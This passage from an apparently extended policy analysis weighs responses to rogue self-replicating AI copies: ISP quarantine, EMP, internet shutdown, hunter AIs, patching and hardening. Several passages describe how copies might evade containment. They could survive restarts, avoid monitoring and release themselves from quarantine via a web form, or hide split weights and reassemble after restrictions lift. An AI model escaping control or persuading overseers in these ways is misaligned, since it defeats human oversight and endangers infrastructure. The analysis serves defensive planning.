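The last column of the table applies this formula to the study's results.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected | Outpaces doubling times longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours | 3.8 days |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours | 6.6 days |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours | 7.2 days |
| Business network, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours | 11.2 days |

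A replicator that doubles every four days would grow about 11-fold in 14 days if nobody interfered, so 1,000 copies would become about 11,000. With quarantine, 8% of those would remain, or about 900. Without notice, 26% would remain, or about 2,900. The email made no measurable difference.

The quarantine result is very close to the threshold. With 40 customers, 92% must mean that 37 were clean. If one more had stayed infected, the figure would have been 90%, and quarantine would have outpaced only replicators with doubling times longer than 4.2 days, so the four-day replicator would have grown. A standard 95% confidence interval for 37 out of 40 runs from about 80% to 97%, which puts the threshold anywhere from 2.7 to 6 days.

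The removal rate was not constant either. Quarantine had cleared 88% of infections by the fifth day, but only another four percentage points in the next nine days. One way to allow for this is to compare how long an infection lasts with how long a copy takes to replace itself. In a population that doubles every four days, a copy makes one successor every 5.8 days on average. The study's figures imply that the average device in the quarantine group was infected for roughly 2.7 of the first 14 days. The population would therefore shrink unless the remaining 8% of infections lasted more than about another 38 days on average. Without notice, the average was already about 5.9 days in the first 14, so the population would grow no matter how quickly the remaining infections were cleared after that.

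Quarantine also limits spread, which the clean-up rate doesn't measure. A quarantined device that can reach only 41 websites can hardly infect strangers' devices, even if its owner takes weeks to clean it. To stop a replicator, it therefore matters more how soon a device is quarantined than how soon it is cleaned.

However, the provider can only quarantine customers it knows are infected. The reports it received each day covered only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' own monitoring detected. If only a tenth of infected homes were in quarantine and the rest received no notice, about 76% of infections would be gone after 14 days. Removal at that rate would outpace the spread only if infections took longer than about 6.8 days to double, which is barely better than doing nothing. Finding more of the infected homes would help much more than improving the instructions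 on the quarantine page.

### Why AI copies could outlast Mirai

Most of the unassisted recovery probably happened because Mirai exists only in a device's working memory and disappears when somebody switches the device off. The business network's slower recovery fits this explanation, since companies tend to leave their equipment on. Çetin and colleagues expected clean-up rates to fall once malware that can survive a restart became common. An AI copy would have its weights in permanent storage and could set itself to start again after a restart. GPU servers, which matter most to a replicator, also run around the clock.

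Reinfection is harder to predict. In the researchers' laboratory, six of seven vulnerable devices caught Mirai again after a restart, in an average of 48 minutes. Yet only 5% of the 97 customers in an earlier part of the study showed signs of reinfection over five months. The researchers could not explain the difference, so the rate for AI copies could be higher than 5%. A replicator using Kimwolf's method could also hide on a second device in the same home and reinfect the first after its owner cleaned it.

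Mirai was also unusually easy to recognise. It constantly tried random addresses, including the unused ones that the researchers were watching, and marked each attempt in the same distinctive way. An AI copy that chose its targets carefully might never contact an unused address. Providers would then have to rely on signs such as large transfers and unusual traffic between homes, which more often have other causes.

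Part of the quarantine procedure works only if the intruder cannot read. Customers could end their own quarantine by explaining on a form how they had fixed the problem. The provider restored the connection at once and withdrew this option only after two more quarantines within 30 days. An agent on the home network might be able to fill in the same form. A provider could prevent this by confirming each release by telephone, but about half of quarantined customers already called the help desk, so quarantining 100,000 homes could lead to around 50,000 calls even without the extra check.

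Quarantine capacity is a problem in any large outbreak. When the quarantine system was full, the provider emailed customers instead, which had no effect. Quarantine is also expensive for providers and can annoy their customers. In the earlier part of the study, 18 of the 97 customers complained that they could not work. Çetin and colleagues think governments may have to make providers responsible for clean-up, because few would otherwise pay for it.

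AI copies on cheap devices would be much more fragile than Mirai in one respect, because a copy split across 15 television boxes stops when any one of them does. If owners cleaned or switched off each box independently, at the rate seen in the group that received no notice, a copy without spare boxes would last about 17 hours on average. It would need at least three days to set up a successor, so the population would die out without any help from responders.

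To survive, such a copy would have to replace lost boxes quickly or restart itself after a box came back on. A copy on a single GPU server would not have to do either. NDTV reports that Zhou and Freeman cite the Mirai figures in support of quarantine, and the evidence does support it for household devices. Home internet providers can do much less about hijacked servers, which are mostly on other companies' networks. Responders would have to contact the data-centre operators and businesses that run those servers and persuade them to take working machines offline.

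## Choosing between emergency shutdown and lasting defence

Some copies will survive a clean-up, because nobody found them or because the owner of a hijacked server refused to switch it off. Governments can then try to stop all the remaining copies at once by attacking the electricity, hardware or networks they depend on. Alternatively, governments can accept that some are still running and limit the harm they can do.

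*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines three drastic measures: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI used against the rogue one. Vermeer told Vox that when such emergencies come up, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

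The paper covers only measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It leaves out local steps such as cutting power to a data centre. It also assumes the worst kind of incident, in which a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

### A nuclear pulse from space

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and other conductors below. The fastest part of the pulse does the most damage to electronics. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, it would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could ruin the small components connected to it. Devices attached to long cables would be damaged more.

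The pulse reaches full strength on the ground only if the warhead explodes less than about 100 kilometres up. It can then affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 square kilometres would get more than three-quarters of the peak strength. It would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States at that level, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. There would also have to be a delay between explosions to let the atmosphere recover.

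Many copies would probably survive even an electromagnetic pulse. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and the buildings that house large data centres may give similar protection. Damage also depends on whether a device is switched on, so a drive of model weights stored in a desk would have a good chance of surviving. Vermeer thinks nobody can learn how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

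The power grid is more vulnerable than the computers because its lines are so long. A pulse might stop many copies by cutting off their electricity, but hospitals and water pumps would lose theirs too. If the AI had backups or shielded robots, people would have disabled the computers and communications they needed to fight it.

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, so one person could order the pulse. To other nuclear powers, it would look like the start of a nuclear war, and they might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If governments know where the copies are, they can cut the power there with much less damage; otherwise, they would have to cover most of the inhabited world with pulses.

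### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would leave copies of the AI running but make it harder for them to reach new machines or work together over long distances. Vermeer considers three ways to cause such a shutdown.

The internet consists of many separately run networks that use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone providers withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But a government would need to control almost all these companies at the same time. There is no official list of the companies, and most are probably outside the United States. Automatic monitoring might also reverse the withdrawals.

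Attacking the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, would be more practical. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many other computers keep copies of the root servers' records, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. A capable AI could avoid the problem by using numerical addresses directly, but most people wouldn't know how, so this method could hurt the public more than the AI.

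Governments could also cut physical connections. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, connections within countries and large companies' private links would still work. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

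Vermeer assumes that the US government could take control of the companies involved, but does not identify a law that would allow it. The Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one. Congress passed that provision long before the internet existed, and it does not bind companies abroad.

A shutdown would disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and the control systems of power and water companies. It would stop agents that call a remotely hosted model, and models split across computers in different homes. But a copy on a hijacked GPU server could keep working and attack other machines on the same local network.

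The main benefit of shutting down the internet would be saving time. Responders who remove 20% a day from 10,000 copies that double every four days need about six months to get down to one copy. If a shutdown stopped all spread, they would need 41 days. But a country could hardly go 41 days without the internet, and responders would struggle to remove 20% a day if they could not send warnings or software fixes over it.

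### Sending AI against the rogue AI

Vermeer's third option comes in two versions. One is "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto the machines a rogue AI uses and waste the computing power it needs. They would have to break into machines, adapt to new ones and survive the rogue AI's attempts to delete them. Ideally they would also have a kill switch, though the rogue AI might find it and use it against them.

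A "hunter/killer AI" would seek out and remove the rogue copies. It would need hacking skills similar to the rogue AI's, the ability to beat an opponent that adapts, and reliable human control. Vermeer suspects the last two requirements may conflict, because waiting for permission could make the hunter lose to the rogue AI. The hunter's main advantage is that it could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power.

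Neither tool could reach a copy on a disconnected machine. Vermin would also slow down or disable computers whose owners had done nothing wrong. Even a hunter that worked as planned could cause trouble. In 2003 the Welchia worm, a much simpler program, entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the Blaster worm, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix, but its traffic overloaded many networks.

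An intelligence agency or an AI developer could probably release such a tool without asking other countries. Doing so would mean breaking into machines around the world without their owners' consent, and the paper does not say who would have the authority to approve that.

Vermeer considers AI tools highly speculative but more likely to work than an internet shutdown or a nuclear pulse, and suggests using them first. An internet shutdown could follow, with the nuclear pulse as a last resort. This order makes sense because AI tools that hunt rogue copies need a working network to reach them, although the copies can use the same network to spread during the hunt. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* instead reserves these tools for after containment, because they don't immediately cut off the computing power, networks and electricity that a rogue AI depends on.

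None of the three measures can reliably remove the last copies. Vermeer concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis and, above all, prevent one.

### What RAND's players found missing

RAND also studied how officials might make such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

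Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. The officials included former deputy secretaries. Invitations went to the departments of defence, state, the treasury and commerce, and to the intelligence agencies.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

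Attribution mattered most because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China was responsible, players saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks, and that help would be very hard to get for a government that had just mobilised against China.

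Tracing an attack to the AI behind it can be slow even when the AI's owner cooperates. OpenAI took four days to connect its own agents to the attack that Hugging Face had announced. Copies on hijacked machines might leave no records for investigators to check.

Players therefore looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

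They found that the government lacked:

- a team able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, perhaps with help from AI companies;
- a way to shut down selected machines, and a list of which infrastructure to unplug first;
- communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised;
- backup systems for finance, food and health care;
- a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI.

Some players thought shutdown switches would have to be physical, since an AI that had taken over a machine might disable a switch in its software. Others worried about security and civil rights if the government could turn off large numbers of privately owned devices. Players also disagreed about whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Doing so could lead people to destroy equipment that responders needed.

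Many players thought an effective response in the second turn might be nearly impossible. Their view is little evidence of how likely such a crisis is, since the organisers had decided in advance that the AI would already be everywhere. The list of missing capabilities is more useful, because most of those capabilities would also help against an ordinary cyberattack.

### Matching the measure to the harm

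*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* tries to fill part of this gap with a scale of responses. It separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately resists control, from accidental ones, in which many systems interact too quickly for people to intervene. Accidental incidents call for circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor. Adversarial incidents call for steps that officials authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

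| Class | Against an AI that resists control | Against an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of single systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human approval of important steps |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying access to computing power, international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks |
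| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting cross-border links |

Class 0 covers anything up to the closure of a single data centre. Class 1 works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can control, which may not be true of copies on household devices. Class 2 could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so the framework reserves it for cases where people are about to lose control altogether.

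The framework says that a measure becomes justified when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measure itself would do. This is a sensible guard against overreaction, but if officials count only damage already done, they will act too late against an AI that could do irreversible harm in one step. It would be better to compare the cost with the harm still to come. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, H the harm it would do, e the share of that harm a shutdown would prevent, and C the cost of the shutdown. A shutdown is worthwhile if

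p × e × H > C.

If a shutdown would cost $500 billion and prevent half the harm, and there is a 20% chance that the threat is real, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed $5 trillion. The botnet Dario Amodei warned of, which might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, would fall well short of that. If better preparation halved the cost, the threshold would fall to $2.5 trillion.

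The value of e is easy to overestimate, because a rogue AI might prepare for a shutdown. In one scenario in the framework, it splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When reports suggest that governments are lifting their restrictions, the program reassembles the AI. The reassembled AI would be slow, but it would have information about why its first attempt failed. It would have to plan ahead and collect stolen logins for many devices, and no experiment has shown a system doing this.

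### Secure defaults and faster patching

Lasting defence aims to make surviving copies less dangerous without having to find them. The easiest measures apply before a device reaches its owner. Since April 2024, British law has banned the sale of internet-connected consumer devices whose default password is easy to guess or the same on every unit. It also requires manufacturers to publish how long they will provide security updates.

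The ban directly addresses the weakness that let the Mirai botnet spread, which was the use of common default passwords. It does nothing for devices that people already own, and it may not help with connections that require no login, like the one in Anthropic's replication test. Still, a replicator cannot easily use the devices that the ban does secure, whichever model the replicator runs.

Software flaws are harder to repair because there are so many of them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among its first partners. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting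 to it.

The model found flaws much faster than people could fix them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

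By October the totals were far larger. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic had found another 5,500 in open-source software, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches, which would cover about 7% of the total if each fixed one flaw. The partners' figures came from only 33 organisations.

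Outsiders have found much less evidence of repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck could trace only 217 fixed flaws to the project after seven months. Part of the difference may be that some companies repair their own products without a public notice, which Anthropic says happens. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who found the data suspicious as early as June, objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it. Until Anthropic publishes more, the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much security has improved.

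Partial repair also helps less than it seems to. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, any one of which lets an attacker in, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Fixing half of a program's 20 flaws lowers the chance of a break-in only to 65%, while fixing 18 lowers it to 19%. Defenders therefore gain most by fixing nearly all the flaws in the most important programs, such as those that run power grids and hospitals, rather than a few flaws in every program.

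Repairs also have to come before an outbreak. The Toronto worm's copies doubled about every 1.6 days. At that rate, and with enough targets, the number of copies would grow about 430-fold in the two weeks an average fix takes. Users then have to install the fix, which can take much longer. Anthropic advises software companies to make updates easier to install, and network managers to test them faster. It also recommends measures that work even when a fix is late, such as safer default settings and a second proof of identity at login.

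### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing also tests whether developers can give defenders a head start with the strongest models. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it merged the project into a programme with three levels of access. The lowest is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. The next adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. The highest is for testing systems such as power grids and flight control, and Anthropic vets members at that level together with the US government.

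OpenAI has been less restrictive. A week after Glasswing began, it offered its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to thousands of defenders whose identities it had verified, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity*. Broader access protects more organisations but creates more accounts that an attacker could steal. OpenAI's approach seems better suited to threats from replicators, which look for the worst-defended machines. Large companies such as Apple and Google already had strong security teams, but a small clinic with one GPU server may have no security staff.

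The lowest level of Anthropic's programme would cover the kind of help that Hugging Face could not get from closed models in July, but only for organisations that had applied in advance. Governments could get round this by registering every hospital and utility automatically, or by having a national security agency run the models on their behalf.

### Services that can run disconnected

A power company that can operate without the internet is harder for a rogue AI to attack, and it also makes an emergency shutdown less disruptive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know the country can survive it. An AI that expected a timely shutdown might also be less willing to risk a takeover, although this would deter only a system that plans ahead and weighs its chances.

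The framework recommends that people keep a physical means of shutting down all large power stations, one that no cyberattack can bypass. Restarting them would require two people to be present. Robots would stop working unless a system under human control regularly renewed their permission to operate. The framework also prioritises supplies of food and medicine, and notes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe.

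For a hospital, running disconnected might mean keeping patient records on a local server, having a generator, and training staff to work from paper. Training is easy to neglect, but staff who have never practised will be slow in an emergency. Regular drills, with the outside connection off for a few hours, would show which equipment unexpectedly depends on a distant server. They would also give governments a realistic estimate of C, the cost of a shutdown, which players in the RAND exercise wanted and did not have.

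In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose basing national policy on resilience. They argue that, however AI develops, the United States should put avoiding disaster on the way to more advanced AI ahead of winning a race or slowing progress. Much of this preparation would be useful even if no AI ever went rogue, because storms and ordinary criminals also cut hospitals off.

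### Whether more computing power is enough

Vermeer's hope for a hunter/killer AI depends on defenders having far more computing power than the hidden copies, and they almost certainly would. If rogue copies ran on five stolen servers with a total of 40 H100 chips, a developer that devoted 100,000 H100s to defence would have 2,500 times as much computing power.

But the defenders have more to protect. If they divided their chips evenly among a million organisations, each would get a tenth of a chip, and copies that concentrated on a single victim would have 400 times as much computing power as its defence. The defenders benefit more from their advantage in chips when they need to do the work only once, such as fixing a widely used program, because the fix protects everybody who installs it. A company's badly configured server has to be fixed individually.

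More computing power also does not always make up for a weaker model. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy range, which GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every completed run. If the hidden copies run a better model than the defenders have, a 2,500-fold advantage in computing power might not be enough. Defenders are in a much stronger position against copies of an older model, and most copies that have survived in hiding for a year are of an older model.

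*Option control*, an essay on AI alignment, examines the more pessimistic hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. If this is true, hardening power grids and repairing software would at best delay a superintelligent AI that survived a shutdown.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent*, reply that even a superintelligence has to obey physics and mathematics. They imagine an AI trying to read a message between two people. As its abilities grow, the defenders move their keys offline, shield the room from radio signals, and finally encrypt the message with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. No amount of computing power can break a correctly used one-time pad.

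The AI could still persuade somebody to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater would therefore require several people to approve any sensitive step. If the AI has a 30% chance of persuading each of four people, independently of the others, its chance of persuading all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Each failed attempt might also expose it. But if a fake emergency that fools one of them would fool all four, the chance stays near 30%.

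*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that these safeguards are too weak. The Stuxnet malware crossed an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks, without a superintelligence's help. Repeated security reviews could take years, which would be too slow against a fast-improving AI, and no cipher would protect against a weapon based on new science. But the paper concedes that the approach might work against some threats. If it worked, it would protect people from any dangerous AI, including open-weight models and systems that obey a malicious owner.

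The objection is strong for a system far beyond human ability, and nobody has shown that hardening would stop one. It is much weaker for the copies that experiments have produced so far, which depended on planted weaknesses, missing passwords and known flaws, all of which hardening removes. Stuxnet is also less discouraging than it looks, because crossing the air gap took a state-backed effort against a particular target, and most air-gapped systems never face one. Where the argument that a single survivor is enough does apply, governments cannot count on hardening to make that survivor tolerable.

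### Which response fits which threat

The choice between shutdown and lasting defence depends on how much harm the surviving copies could do, whether they are multiplying faster than responders remove them, and how disruptive a shutdown would be. In this table, a low-disruption shutdown affects one company or facility, and a high-disruption one affects a whole country's networks or power.

| Harm the copies could do | Number of copies | Cost of shutdown | Response |
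|---|---|---|---|
| Limited and recoverable | Falling | Low or high | No shutdown; keep removing copies and repair the flaws they use |
| Limited and recoverable | Growing | Low | Isolate the facility or close the accounts involved |
| Limited and recoverable | Growing | High | Quarantine infected machines one by one; speed up patching |
| Serious, such as attacks on hospitals | Falling | Low or high | Disconnect the likely targets and run them locally |
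| Serious, such as attacks on hospitals | Growing | Low | Shut down now; investigate afterwards |
| Serious, such as attacks on hospitals | Growing | High | Disconnect the targets; cut off GPU servers first; split networks for a fixed period if growth continues |
| Irreversible and imminent | Falling or growing | Low | Shut down at once, even on weak evidence |
| Irreversible and imminent | Falling or growing | High | Shut down if p × e × H exceeds C; guard weapons, laboratories and power stations whatever the decision |

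The number of copies makes no difference in the last two rows because one copy may be enough to do the harm. For the same reason, a country-wide shutdown that reaches most but not all copies may have a low value of e. Guarding what a surviving copy would need to do harm could achieve more.

Officials should set the conditions for ending a large shutdown before they order one. If 1,000 copies are running when a network goes down, and nobody removes any of them or repairs the flaw they used, all 1,000 will resume spreading when it comes back. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* suggests restarting data centres in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. Hospitals and water companies could reconnect last, since they would be the most attractive targets and, if they had practised working offline, the best able to wait.
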